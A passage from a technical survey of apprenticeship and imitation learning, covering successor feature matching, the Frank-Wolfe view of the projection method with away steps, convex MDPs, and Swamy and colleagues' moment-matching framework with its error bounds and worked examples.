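Later work found further weaknesses and addressed some of them. The reward −log D is never negative, so a policy can collect more reward by making a run last longer. This helps on tasks like Cartpole, where a run ends when the pole falls. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, tested only on fixed-length runs, citing evidence of such biases. They also say that training a policy against a classifier is hard to stabilise. Adversarial methods often need a penalty on the classifier's gradients, a special optimiser and careful tuning.

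GAIL's classifier also reveals little about what the expert wants, since it outputs 1/2 everywhere when the learner matches the expert perfectly. A successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can recover rewards that remain useful when the environment's dynamics change, according to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021). Neural rewards are hard to interpret, however. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) returns to a compact reward built from state features that its algorithm selects automatically.

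### Matching successor features

Jain and colleagues went back to feature expectations and learned the features themselves. Their method, successor feature matching (SFM), relies on successor features, which are the feature expectations from a given state and action onwards:

μ(π | s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and first action a.

Averaging the successor features over starting states and first actions gives μ(π). Their dot product with a weight vector w is Q_w(s, a), so one set of successor features gives the value of every action under every linear reward. The successor features also equal the current features plus γ times the expected successor features from the next state. A neural network can therefore learn them from single steps, by reducing the squared difference between its prediction for (s, a) and φ(s) + γμ(π | s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state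 and action.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and store its transitions.
2. Compute the expert's discounted feature totals from the demonstrated states.
3. Update the successor features on stored transitions.
4. Estimate the apprentice's feature expectations and set ŵ = μ_E − μ(π).
5. Change the policy so that its actions in the stored states have a higher value of ŵ · μ(π | s, a).
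6. Update the features φ.

SFM doesn't need to train an adversary because the reward that best separates expert from apprentice has a formula. This was already true of the linear class in 2016. SFM adds learned features and a way to reuse old experience. For step 4, it averages μ(π | s, a) − γμ(π | s′, a′) over stored transitions, with a and a′ drawn from the current policy, and divides by 1 − γ. Along a trajectory, the discounted sum of these differences telescopes to the value of μ at the start. This identity holds only if transitions from step t have weight γ^t. A program that samples its stored transitions uniformly, as is usual, gets roughly the average of μ over all the states visited.

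SFM doesn't need the expert's actions if the features depend only on the state, so it could in principle learn from video or motion capture. In the experiments it had one demonstration per task and a million steps of its own practice, on ten simulated walking and running tasks. Averaging the published returns over the tasks gives the following, out of a possible 1,000. The last column is for a weaker policy optimiser:

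| Method | Uses expert's actions | Main test | Weaker optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | No | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO (GAIL on state transitions) | No | 676 | 562 |
| Adversarial moment matching | No | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO (adversarial) | No | 613 | – |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | 139 | – |
| IQ-Learn (non-adversarial) | Yes | 122 | – |

SFM scored highest on six of the ten tasks, and an adversarial method scored highest on each of the other four. Jain and colleagues wrote their own versions of GAIfO and moment matching, so those two methods' scores depend partly on the implementation.

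SFM's performance still depends heavily on the choice of features. It scored its 810 with features trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. Features trained adversarially average 731, and features from an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs states, average 707. Features trained to infer the action between two states average 555, about the same as a random, untrained network at 553, and features that encode travel time between states average 534. With any of these last three, SFM would have finished behind GAIfO. The comparison also favours SFM somewhat because the researchers identified the best features on the same ten tasks. They concede that learned features are not guaranteed to be able to express the expert's reward, and that the apprentice still has to discover good behaviour through exploration.

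### Labels in words

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds a feature gap by comparing verbal descriptions. A program labels each recorded action with the task's progress, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict these labels. The apprentice incurs a loss whenever its action makes the expert's label less likely than the expert's own action did. Δ is the expected discounted total of this loss over the expert's states.

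The bound assumes that, for any two actions in the same state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their label distributions is at least c times the squared distance between their features. It also assumes that an action's value is linear in the features, with a weight vector of length at most w_max. Under these assumptions, the discounted sum of the squared feature distances between the expert's and the apprentice's actions is at most Δ/c, and the expert outperforms the apprentice by at most w_max √(Δ/(c(1 − γ))).

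The proof holds under these assumptions, but its feature gap compares single actions in states the expert visits, whereas the 2004 gap compares totals over whole runs. If the expert randomises, even a perfect copy has a positive Δ, because two independent draws from the same policy can differ.

The assumption about labels is hard to meet in practice. On a task of putting a lid on a box, cloning succeeded in 54.8 per cent of runs. Adding accurate labels raised this to 80.4 per cent, but randomly shuffled labels gave only 55.6 per cent. The accurate labels came from hand-written rules about quantities such as object distance and gripper status, so a designer still had to decide what mattered in each task.

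## The geometry behind the projection method, and faster versions from 2019

In the guard example, the projection method needs about four times as many rounds each time the tolerance is halved. Zahavy and colleagues traced this to the shape of the set of achievable feature expectations and showed how a small change to the algorithm avoids the slowness.

### The feature expectations polytope

The feature expectations of each deterministic policy are a point in k dimensions. The set of all weighted averages of these points is the feature expectations polytope, K. Every point in K gives the feature expectations of some mixed policy, and every corner gives those of a deterministic one. With S states and A actions, K can have up to A^S corners. Any two points of K are at most D = √k/(1 − γ) apart, a bound taken from the 2004 proof.

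The guard's polytope is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which correspond to staying in the corridor, room 1 and room 2, respectively. The patrolling expert is at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the longest side.

If the apprentice's feature expectations are x, its largest possible shortfall under weights of length at most 1 is the distance ‖μ_E − x‖. Minimizing that shortfall therefore means finding the point of K nearest to μ_E, which is μ_E itself if μ_E is exact. If μ_E is an estimate that lies outside K, no policy can do better than the nearest point.

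### The Frank-Wolfe method

Projecting onto a set means finding its nearest point. Projecting onto K directly would require a description of K, which may have too many corners to list. The Frank-Wolfe method of 1956 minimises a convex function h over a convex set without projecting. From the current point x, it finds the point y of the set that minimises ∇h(x) · y, then moves part of the way from x to y. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the set, so it is also in the set.

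For apprenticeship learning, Zahavy and colleagues take h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖², whose gradient is x − μ_E. Each line of the Frank-Wolfe method then becomes a line of the 2004 algorithm:

| Frank-Wolfe method | Projection method |
|---|---|
| Compute the gradient, x − μ_E | Set the weights to its negative, w = μ_E − x |
| Find the y in K that minimises ∇h(x) · y | Solve the MDP for the reward w · φ(s); y is the new policy's feature expectations |
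| Choose the step λ that minimises h on the line from x to y | Project μ_E onto that line |
| Move to x + λ(y − x) | Update the mixture's feature expectations |

The second row holds because minimising ∇h(x) · y is the same as maximising w · y, the value of a policy under the weights w. A planner can find this maximum without listing the corners. The third row holds because h is half the squared distance to μ_E, so its lowest point on the line is the projection of μ_E onto that line. Zahavy and colleagues remark that the "projection method" is projection-free, because it projects only onto lines and never onto the polytope.

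### A bound without the logarithm

The equivalence gives a better bound at once. A standard theorem states that after t rounds of the Frank-Wolfe method, h exceeds its minimum over K by at most 2D²/(t + 1). A distance of ε to the nearest point corresponds to a gap of at least ε²/2, so O(D²/ε²) rounds are enough, or

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) ).

For an exact μ_E, the inequality from the 2004 proof leads to the same result. Writing d for the distance to the expert before a round and d′ for the distance after it, that inequality implies

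d′² ≤ d² · D²/(D² + d²), and therefore 1/d′² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D².

Each round adds at least 1/D² to the inverse squared distance, so after n rounds the distance is at most D/√n, which is no more than ε once n ≥ D²/ε². The bound in the 2004 proof includes a logarithm because it treats every round as shrinking the distance only as much as the final round does, although early rounds shrink it more.

For the guard with a tolerance of 0.05, the bound falls from about 5,350 rounds to 800.

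### Why ordinary steps zigzag

Each ordinary step moves towards a corner of the polytope. When the best step length lies between 0 and 1, the new distance to the expert is the old distance times the sine of the angle between the step and the straight line to the expert. At (0.3, 0.4), the step towards room 1 is at 56 degrees to that line and leaves 83 per cent of the distance. By round 5, the angle is 65 degrees and the step leaves 90 per cent.

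The angle keeps growing towards 90 degrees. The guard differs from the expert mostly in the probability still assigned to the corridor, and removing that probability means moving straight towards the long side of the triangle. But steps towards room 1 or room 2 run almost parallel to that side.

This problem does not arise when μ_E is well inside the polytope. Suppose every point within a distance r of μ_E is achievable. Then, under the weights w = μ_E − x, some policy beats the expert by at least r‖w‖, and the step towards the best policy multiplies the distance to μ_E by at most √(1 − r²/D²). This bound stays the same however close the apprentice gets.

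However, a competent expert's feature expectations are usually on the boundary of K. If the expert is optimal for a reward under which policies differ in value, its feature expectations cannot be in the interior, because every interior point has a neighbour in K that scores higher under that reward. Zahavy and colleagues consider mixing the expert's feature expectations with those of a random policy to move the target inside. They reject the idea because an estimated μ_E may lie outside K, at an unknown distance and in an unknown direction. The Frank-Wolfe method is also faster on sets with curved boundaries, such as balls, but this does not help here because K is a polytope, which has flat faces.

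### Stepping away from a bad policy

Philip Wolfe proposed a remedy in 1970: besides moving towards a good corner, the method may move away from a bad one. In apprenticeship learning, the apprentice keeps a list of its policies and their probabilities, and each round works as follows:

1. Set w = μ_E − x and find the best policy for these weights, with feature expectations y.
2. Find the policy on the list with the lowest value under w, with feature expectations z.
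3. Compare w · (y − x) with w · (x − z). If the first is larger, take an ordinary step in the direction y − x. Otherwise take an away step in the direction x − z.
4. Choose the step length λ that brings x closest to the expert. An ordinary step has a limit of 1. An away step has a limit of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the bad policy, because at that length its probability reaches zero.
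5. Update the probabilities. After an away step, the bad policy has probability (1 + λ)p − λ, and every other probability is multiplied by 1 + λ. A policy whose probability reaches zero leaves the list.

(The published listing has 1 − λ instead of 1 + λ in the formula for the bad policy, so its probabilities would not add up to 1.)

At (0.3, 0.4), the guard's mixture assigns probability 0.3 to the corridor, 0.3 to room 1 and 0.4 to room 2. With weights of (0.2, 0.1), the mixture is worth 0.1, room 1 is worth 0.2 and the corridor is worth 0. Both comparisons in step 3 equal 0.1, and the rule is to take the away step when they tie. Its direction is (0.3, 0.4), only 27 degrees from the direction of the weights. The best length is λ = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, just under the limit of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The step moves the mixture to (0.42, 0.56) and lowers the corridor's probability from 0.3 to 0.02.

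| Round | Step | New point | Distance | Distance with ordinary steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Towards room 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 3 | Away from corridor | (0.42, 0.56) | 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 4 | Towards room 1 | (0.491, 0.491) | 0.012 | 0.163 |
| 5 | Away from corridor | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.0002 | 0.148 |

With away steps, the guard comes within 0.01 of the expert after five rounds instead of about 1,250. Each round takes only a little extra work because step 2 only compares policies whose feature expectations the apprentice already has.

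### A linear rate

With away steps, the error shrinks by a constant factor over time, which optimisers call linear convergence. Let h* be the smallest value of h on the polytope, x₀ the starting point and x_t the point after t rounds. Then

h(x_t) − h* ≤ (h(x₀) − h*) exp(−ρt), with ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k).

Zahavy and colleagues state the bound for h itself, which is correct if the expert's point lies in K, because then h* = 0. If an estimated point lies outside K, h* is positive and h can never fall below it, so only the gap h − h* shrinks to zero. Peña and Wirth (2026) accordingly give the rate for the gap in *Calculus of the Facial Distance*.

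C is the facial distance of the polytope. This is the smallest distance between any face, such as a corner or an edge, and the set of all weighted averages of the corners not on that face. Peña and Rodríguez introduced this description in *Polytope conditioning and linear convergence of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2015). It is equivalent to the pyramidal width that Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi had used to prove the rate in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (2015).

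The proof depends on a geometric inequality. With x* for the nearest achievable point, it states that

w · (y − z) ≥ C · w · (x* − x)/‖x* − x‖.

So if moving straight towards x* would help, the best and worst policies must differ noticeably under w. Because h is a squared distance, w · (x* − x) is at least g + ½‖x* − x‖², where g is the gap h(x) − h*. That sum is at least √(2g) ‖x* − x‖, so w · (y − z) ≥ C√(2g). The two quantities in step 3 add up to w · (y − z), so the larger is at least half of it. A step of the best length in that direction lowers h by at least (C√(2g)/2)²/(2D²) = gC²/(4D²).

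The exception is an away step that stops early because the bad policy's probability has reached zero. Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conditional Gradient Methods* that each of these "drop steps" removes a policy from the list, and only an ordinary step can add one. At most half of all steps are therefore drop steps, which is why ρ has an 8 instead of a 4.

The max-margin method converges at a linear rate without away steps. According to *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, it is the fully corrective Frank-Wolfe method, which recomputes the best mixture of all its policies in every round. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi's proof of the linear rate also covers that variant. This fits the guard's max-margin run, which found an exact match after two planner calls.

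### How small the facial distance can be

In the guard's triangle, the smallest distance is from the corridor's corner to the long side, so C = 0.707. With D = 1.414, ρ is 1/32. The theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after 273 rounds, compared with 20,000 for the ordinary bound.

The guarantee gets worse as the dimension d grows. In *Facial Distance and Diameter*, Deza, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2026) proved that the ratio of C to the polytope's diameter is at most about √(2/d), and that only a regular simplex (the generalisation of an equilateral triangle) reaches the exact limit. The guaranteed number of rounds therefore grows in proportion to d even for the best possible shape.

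If the apprentice could set every feature independently of the others, the polytope would be a cube. Peña and Wirth give the facial distance of a cube as its side divided by √k, so C/D = 1/k and ρ = 1/(8k²). With 15 features and a tolerance of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the linear bound is about 13,000 rounds and the ordinary bound is about 1,500. The linear bound is useful mainly when the match must be close. At a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 21,000 rounds, compared with 150,000 for the ordinary bound.

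C has no general lower limit above zero. Peña and Wirth construct a polytope with five corners in three dimensions whose facial distance can be arbitrarily close to zero. A small C weakens the guarantee but doesn't always make the algorithm slow. Suppose the guard can also stand at a spot with feature expectations (0.505, 0.505), just beyond the long side of the triangle. C falls to 0.007, and the theorem allows more than 440,000 rounds just to halve the distance. Yet the actual run from the corridor finishes in one round, because the planner picks the new spot and the line towards it passes through the expert's feature expectations.

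The units of the features also affect ρ. If the designer records attention to room 2 on a scale from 0 to 0.1, the triangle becomes thin and ρ falls by a factor of about 25. A designer usually cannot compute C, because that requires knowing the faces of the polytope. Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding C using properties of the MDP as an open problem.

### Two simulated tests

Zahavy and colleagues compared ordinary and away steps on a 5-by-5 grid and on a three-lane driving simulator whose features were speed, collisions and off-road driving. The algorithms had neither an exact planner nor exact feature expectations. They planned by Q-learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, and estimated feature expectations from simulated runs:

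| Test | Rounds | Q-learning steps per round | Runs per estimate | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Driving | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |

Averaged over ten repetitions, away steps brought the apprentice clearly closer to the expert's feature expectations in both tests. The advantage grew when the researchers used more computation for planning and estimation, as one would expect if noise had been hiding part of it. The researchers did not test the max-margin method, MWAL or LPAL, so the results show that away steps improve on the projection method, but not that they are the fastest option.

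Zahavy and colleagues also give a stochastic version for apprentices that must estimate their own feature expectations from simulated runs. It has the ordinary bound on the number of rounds, but the number of runs in each round grows with the square of the round number. Halving the guaranteed distance therefore takes four times as many rounds and about 64 times as many runs in total.

### Matching as one convex objective among many

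*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* extends this view from feature expectations to occupancy measures. The goal in a convex MDP is to find the occupancy measure x that minimises a convex function f(x). If f is linear, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If f is the distance to the expert's occupancy measure, it is apprenticeship learning, and if f is negative entropy, the agent explores as evenly as it can. Matching feature expectations is also a convex MDP, because feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measure.

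At every point, a convex function f equals the highest of its tangent planes, so minimising it can be written as a game. One player chooses a cost for each state-action pair, and the other chooses a policy to keep the total cost low. When f is a distance, the type of distance determines which costs are allowed. For Euclidean distance, the cost vector can have any Euclidean length up to 1. If the distance is instead the largest difference in any single entry, the absolute values of the costs can sum to at most 1.

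Known algorithms correspond to different strategies for the two players. If the cost player always uses the best cost in hindsight and the policy player solves the resulting MDP, the result is the Frank-Wolfe method. If the cost player uses multiplicative weights instead, the result is MWAL. In GAIL, the cost player also uses the best cost in hindsight, but the policy player only improves the policy slightly each time. In every case, the average policy's objective exceeds the optimum by no more than the sum of the two players' average regrets.

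The title means that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is enough if its reward can change from round to round. A fixed reward is not always enough. It always has an optimal deterministic policy, but some convex objectives, such as matching the patrolling guard from the corners of the triangle, have no deterministic solution.

The linear rate does not automatically carry over to the wider view. The squared distance is strongly convex in the feature expectations, so it curves upwards in every direction, but as a function of the occupancy measure it is flat in any direction that leaves the feature expectations unchanged. The rate for feature matching therefore comes from working in the smaller polytope K.

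### A quantum version

Ambainis and Lim looked for savings inside each round. Their quantum algorithm follows the max-margin loop, with the same bound on the number of rounds as their classical version, and replaces the main steps with quantum subroutines. The table leaves out logarithmic factors; n is the number of policies found so far, and ε is the error allowed in the step concerned:

| Step | Classical cost | Quantum cost |
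|---|---|---|
| Estimate feature expectations | k/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | √k/(ε(1 − γ)²) |
| Solve the MDP | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | S√A/(ε(1 − γ)^1.5) |
| Find the max-margin weights | (n + k)/ε² | √n/ε⁴ + √k/ε⁸ |

The gain is quadratic in the number of features and the number of actions, but not in the number of states. The last row is the weak point, because keeping the whole loop accurate to ε requires weights accurate to about (1 − γ)²ε³, which turns √k/ε⁸ into √k/((1 − γ)¹⁶ε²⁴). For k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10⁴⁰ operations per round, ignoring constants. The classical version of the step takes about 10¹⁵. The projection method would avoid the step, since it finds its weights with k subtractions.

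The algorithm also assumes a quantum memory that holds the features and can be read and written in superposition (at many addresses at once). It needs similar access to the transition probabilities and the policies, with each query taking constant time. This includes the expert's policy, because the algorithm estimates μ_E with the same quantum subroutine. A human driver cannot provide such access, so the apprentice would have to estimate μ_E by averaging ordinary recordings.

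The stopping rule also needs correcting. It measures the distance from the expert to the nearest single policy instead of the nearest mixture, so for the guard, with a tolerance of 0.1, the loop would never stop.

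## Moment matching as a common framework, from 2021

The game between a policy player and a cost player covers feature expectation matching, MWAL and GAIL. Behavioural cloning does not obviously fit this game, because the cloned policy never runs during training. Methods that query the expert during training do not obviously fit either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, described all of these methods as ways of matching moments. A moment is the expected value of some function of behaviour. The methods differ in which function they average and whose states they average it over. These two choices determine what the learner needs for training and how fast its losses can grow with the length of the task.

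The framework uses a fixed horizon of H steps, no discounting, and rewards between −1 and 1. J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and the imitation gap is J(π_E) − J(π).

### Matching rewards

The learner doesn't know the true reward but assumes that it belongs to some class of functions. The imitation gap is then at most the gap under the worst function f in the class:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f of [ E_{π_E} Σ f(s_t, a_t) − E_π Σ f(s_t, a_t) ].

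Both sums run over the H steps. Ho and colleagues minimised the discounted version of this maximum in 2016. For the linear class, the maximum is again the distance ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂, with feature expectations now undiscounted sums over H steps. Feature expectation matching is therefore reward-moment matching with a linear class, while GAIL searches a much larger class.

The second average depends on where the learner's own policy leads, so reward matching needs the environment or a model of it.

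### The performance difference lemma

A learner can also match action values. Q^π_t(s, a) is the expected total reward from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. V^π_t(s) is the average of Q^π_t(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, connects these values to the imitation gap. For any two policies π and π′,

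J(π) − J(π′) = E_π Σ_t [ Q^{π′}_t(s_t, a_t) − V^{π′}_t(s_t) ].

The term in brackets is called the advantage. It measures how much better it is to take action a_t once and then follow π′ than to follow π′ straight away.

To prove the lemma, let J_t be the expected total reward of an agent that follows π for the first t steps and π′ for the rest. Then J_0 = J(π′) and J_H = J(π). The agents for J_t and J_{t−1} reach step t in the same way and differ only in which policy they use there, so J_t − J_{t−1} is the expected advantage at step t. Adding these differences over all steps gives the lemma.

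With the expert and the learner in the two roles, the lemma expresses the imitation gap in two ways:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_{π_E} Σ_t [ Q^π_t(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π} Q^π_t(s_t, a) ],

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π Σ_t [ E_{a∼π_E} Q^{π_E}_t(s_t, a) − Q^{π_E}_t(s_t, a_t) ].

The first formula averages over the expert's states and uses the learner's action values. The learner can compute its own action probabilities in the recorded states, so it needs only the recordings. Swamy and colleagues call this off-policy Q-value matching, or off-Q. Behavioural cloning is an off-Q method, because a learner that reproduces the expert's action probabilities in every recorded state matches all of these moments.

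The second formula averages over the learner's states and uses the expert's action values. This method, called on-policy matching or on-Q, requires running the learner's policy and then querying the expert for what it would have done in the states the learner visited.

Neither set of action values is known, so the learner again guards against the worst function in a class. For off-Q matching, this class has to be large. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a thesis that restates and extends the framework, gives the example of a maze, where the reward only has to mark the goal but the action values have to encode the distance to it from every other position.

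### Three bounds on the imitation gap

Training rarely ends in a perfect match. Let ε be the worst remaining mismatch per step, as a fraction of the largest mismatch possible in one step. Over H steps, the imitation gap is then at most H times ε times that largest possible mismatch.

Averages of a reward between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so reward matching has a gap of at most 2εH. Action values can lie anywhere between −H and H and differ by up to 2H, which gives off-Q matching a bound of 2εH². For on-Q matching, the largest mismatch is the recoverability constant L, defined by

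|Q^{π_E}_t(s, a) − V^{π_E}_t(s)| ≤ L

for every state, action and step, and for every reward in the class. L is the most that a single action can change the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound for on-Q matching is εLH.

| What the learner matches | Needs the environment | Needs to query the expert | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | O(εH) |
| Action values on the expert's states (off-Q) | No | No | O(εH²) |
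| Action values on its own states (on-Q) | Yes | Yes | O(εLH) |

The bounds hold for every algorithm of each type, regardless of how it searches for a policy, and they don't depend on the number of states. They assume the averages are exact, so the error from estimating them with finite samples must be added.

H appears in the table because the table's ε is a per-step fraction. The 2004 guarantee has no corresponding factor because its ε is the distance between total feature expectations.

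### The cliff

Swamy and colleagues use an example they call Cliff to show that the bounds for reward matching and off-Q matching can be improved by at most constant factors. An agent walks along a cliff edge. At each step it can continue or jump, and after a jump it stays at the bottom for the rest of the task. It receives a penalty of 1 for jumping and for each later step at the bottom. The expert never jumps.

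Suppose the learner jumps with probability p at the first step and otherwise copies the expert. A jump loses H in total, so the imitation gap is pH. Both versions of the performance difference lemma give this gap, because the first step contributes pH and the other steps contribute nothing.

Reward matching counts the full cost of the fall, which averages p per step. A mismatch of ε therefore allows p to be about ε, and the gap is about εH. Off-Q matching compares the two policies only in states that the expert visits, where they differ at one step out of H, so the mismatch averaged over all steps is p/H of the largest possible value. The same ε therefore allows p to be about εH, and the gap is about εH².

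With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the reward-matching learner jumps with probability 0.001 and loses 0.1 on average. The off-Q learner can jump with probability 0.1 and lose 10 on average.

### Compounding errors and recoverability

A cloned policy is more likely to make small mistakes throughout a task than one large mistake at the start. In a second example, Loop, the goal is to spend time in state s₁. A wrong action leads to s₂, and an expert there would return to s₁ at once. But the expert never takes the wrong action, so the recordings contain no information about what to do in s₂.

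Suppose a clone has a 0.001 probability per step of leaving s₁ by mistake and never returns from s₂. Each step in s₂ adds 1 to its loss. Its average loss is 4.8 over 100 steps and 18.6 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. This growth is called compounding error. A learner that makes the mistake equally often but returns on the next step has an average loss of only 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

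Both forms of on-policy matching can teach the learner to return. Reward matching penalises the time it spends in s₂, and on-Q matching lets it query the expert for the action to take there.

The two examples differ in recoverability. In Loop, a wrong action leads to one step outside s₁ before the expert gets back, so L = 1. (If the class contains every reward between −1 and 1, L rises to 4, because the wrong action and the return trip can each reduce the total reward by 2. It still doesn't depend on H.) In Cliff, jumping at the first step reduces the total reward from 0 to −H, and the expert can't recover any of it afterwards, so L = H.

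The bound εLH therefore grows at the same rate as the reward-matching bound in Loop and the off-Q bound in Cliff. Swamy and colleagues prove a lower bound of only εH for on-Q matching, but Cliff implies a stronger one. The learner's jump creates a total mismatch of pH out of a possible LH = H². A mismatch of ε again allows p to be εH, which gives a gap of εH² = εLH.

L depends on the reward class as well as the expert. If a guard spends one step in the wrong room, the loss is small when the owner cares about average attention, but large when one unwatched moment ruins the whole shift.

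### When a small mismatch is itself hard to reach

The εH bound for reward matching doesn't rule out compounding error, because it doesn't limit how large ε can be. A third example, Unicycle, is like Loop except that s₂ has no exit. A learner that makes a mistake with a small probability κ at each step loses about κH²/2, however it was trained. Querying the expert in s₂ doesn't help because only one action is available there.

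This is consistent with the bound because the learner's average loss per step is about κH/2, so its reward mismatch grows with the horizon even though it slips no more often. To keep the average loss at 0.01 per step, its slip probability must be at most about 0.0002 when H = 100 and 0.00002 when H = 1,000. Swamy and colleagues conclude that neither reward matching nor on-Q matching is a cure-all when mistakes cannot be undone. Reward matching can also require an exponentially large search for a good policy.

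### Whose recovery counts

The 2021 definition of L asks how well the expert would recover from a mistake. Swamy's thesis adds conditions that distinguish between the expert's recovery and the learner's. Let K^π(s) be the largest advantage over π that any action can have in state s under any reward in the class. The class contains the negative of every reward, so K^π(s) also limits how much an action can cost. For any learner π,

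gap ≤ E_π Σ_t K^{π_E}(s_t) ‖π_E(·|s_t) − π(·|s_t)‖₁,

where the last factor adds up the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. This follows from the on-Q form of the lemma, with each advantage replaced by its largest possible size. The off-Q form gives a matching bound that averages over the expert's states and uses K^π, the learner's own ability to recover.

Swamy points out that both bounds can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the expert in Loop would freeze if put in s₂. It never enters s₂, so its demonstrations and performance stay the same, but K^{π_E} is now close to H at the start of the task. For a learner that slips with probability 0.001 and returns at once, the first bound on the loss is about 20 over 100 steps, although the true loss is 0.1.

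The thesis's tighter bound compares the learner with a third policy π*, which can be any policy at all:

gap ≤ (worst gap between π_E and π*) + E_π Σ_t K^{π*}(s_t) ‖π*(·|s_t) − π(·|s_t)‖₁.

In the example, suppose π* stays in s₁ like the expert but returns from s₂. It performs exactly as well as the expert, K^{π*} is 1, and the bound falls to 0.2. The bound depends on whether some policy as good as the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

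This version also suits a learner whose policy class does not contain the expert's policy, a case that the 2021 analysis mostly excluded. Foster, Block and Misra argued in 2024 that compounding error is milder than earlier work suggested when the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Swamy replies that the thesis is mainly about learners that cannot do so.

### Primal and dual algorithms

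In all three forms of matching, a policy player tries to keep the mismatch small and a discriminator picks the function f that makes it large. Swamy and colleagues sort the algorithms by which player learns slowly. In a primal algorithm, the policy player learns slowly, using a no-regret algorithm, while the discriminator always gives its best response. In a dual algorithm, the roles are reversed.

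The primal guarantee has a short proof. The expert's policy has a mismatch of zero against every f, so a no-regret policy player that could have chosen it has an average mismatch of at most δ after enough rounds. At least one round has a mismatch no larger than the average. The discriminator chose the f with the largest mismatch in that round, so that round's policy has a mismatch of at most δ against every f. The learner can keep this one policy instead of a mixture.

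A dual algorithm needs a modification to end with a single policy, because the planner's best reply can change abruptly as the weights change. In the MWAL example, the guard kept switching between the doorway and room 2, and only the mixture performed well. Swamy and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the planner's objective, which makes the reply change smoothly. The best reply to the average discriminator is then close to optimal in the original game.

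| What the learner matches | Primal | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | GAIL | Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithms, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy, SQIL, AdRIL |
| Action values on the expert's states | ValueDICE, AdVIL | – |
| Action values on its own states | DAgger, guided policy search, DAeQuIL | – |

MWAL is also a dual method, since it sets the reward by multiplicative weights and a planner then finds a policy for that reward. The thesis, however, associates Syed and Schapire with a primal algorithm. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues listed no dual algorithm for either form of action-value matching.

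### AdVIL, AdRIL and DAeQuIL

Swamy and colleagues built one new algorithm for each row of the table. They tested the first two on simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, with five runs per method.

AdVIL (Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning) matches action values on the expert's states, so it can train entirely on recordings. One network, v, scores state-action pairs, and another represents the policy. AdVIL adjusts v to raise the average of v(s, a) over the learner's actions minus its average over the expert's, and adjusts the policy to lower the same quantity. The learning rate for v is 100 times the policy's, which keeps v close to a best response to the current policy. On most tasks, AdVIL matched behavioural cloning and ValueDICE, an earlier adversarial method that also trains on recordings. AdVIL needed 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, where ValueDICE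 took 500,000. Training for longer could make the policy collapse, although sudden swings in the training loss were a warning sign.

AdRIL (Adversarial Reward-moment Imitation Learning) matches reward moments and computes its discriminator from a formula. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 at every state-action pair in the demonstrations, slightly negative at pairs from the learner's earlier runs and zero elsewhere. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on this reward, and AdRIL then updates the reward with the new runs. SQIL uses a similar reward but never updates it. AdRIL outperformed GAIL on both tasks, and its performance didn't suddenly collapse as SQIL's did. On HalfCheetah it learned a strong policy from five demonstrations, far fewer than cloning needed. However, it needed careful tuning of how often the reward changed, and the researchers used a different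 sampling rule for each task.

These tasks are a weak test of the theory. With 25 demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored 2,083 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 2,154, and 2,526 on Ant against 2,585. Compounding error can't have been much of a problem here, so the results give little evidence of how the methods compare on tasks where it is.

DAeQuIL (DAgger-esque Qu-moment Imitation Learning) builds on DAgger, a 2011 method in which each round the learner runs its policy, the expert labels the states the learner visited, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. DAeQuIL adds a discriminator, which each round finds the function f that best separates the learner's actions from the expert's labels. It then trains the policy against every f found so far, applying each f to the states from the round that produced it.

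The main test was a toy drone flying through a forest. The expert swerved left around some trees and right around others. DAgger, which learned the average action, flew straight into the first tree. For DAeQuIL, the researchers supplied two moments: a warning of an imminent crash, and the size of the change in heading. The expert makes large changes whenever the warning is on, so the drone learned to swerve in either direction and got much farther. On a moon-landing task without hand-picked moments, DAeQuIL and DAgger did about equally well. The advantage in the forest thus came from a designer who knew which moments to match, much as the 2004 method relied on a designer to choose the features. DAgger's failure there was also partly due to its squared-error loss, which favors averaging.

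DAeQuIL does not quite solve the on-Q game, because it trains on states from old policies. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, avoid this with an algorithm called OVI, which learns the policy one time step at a time:

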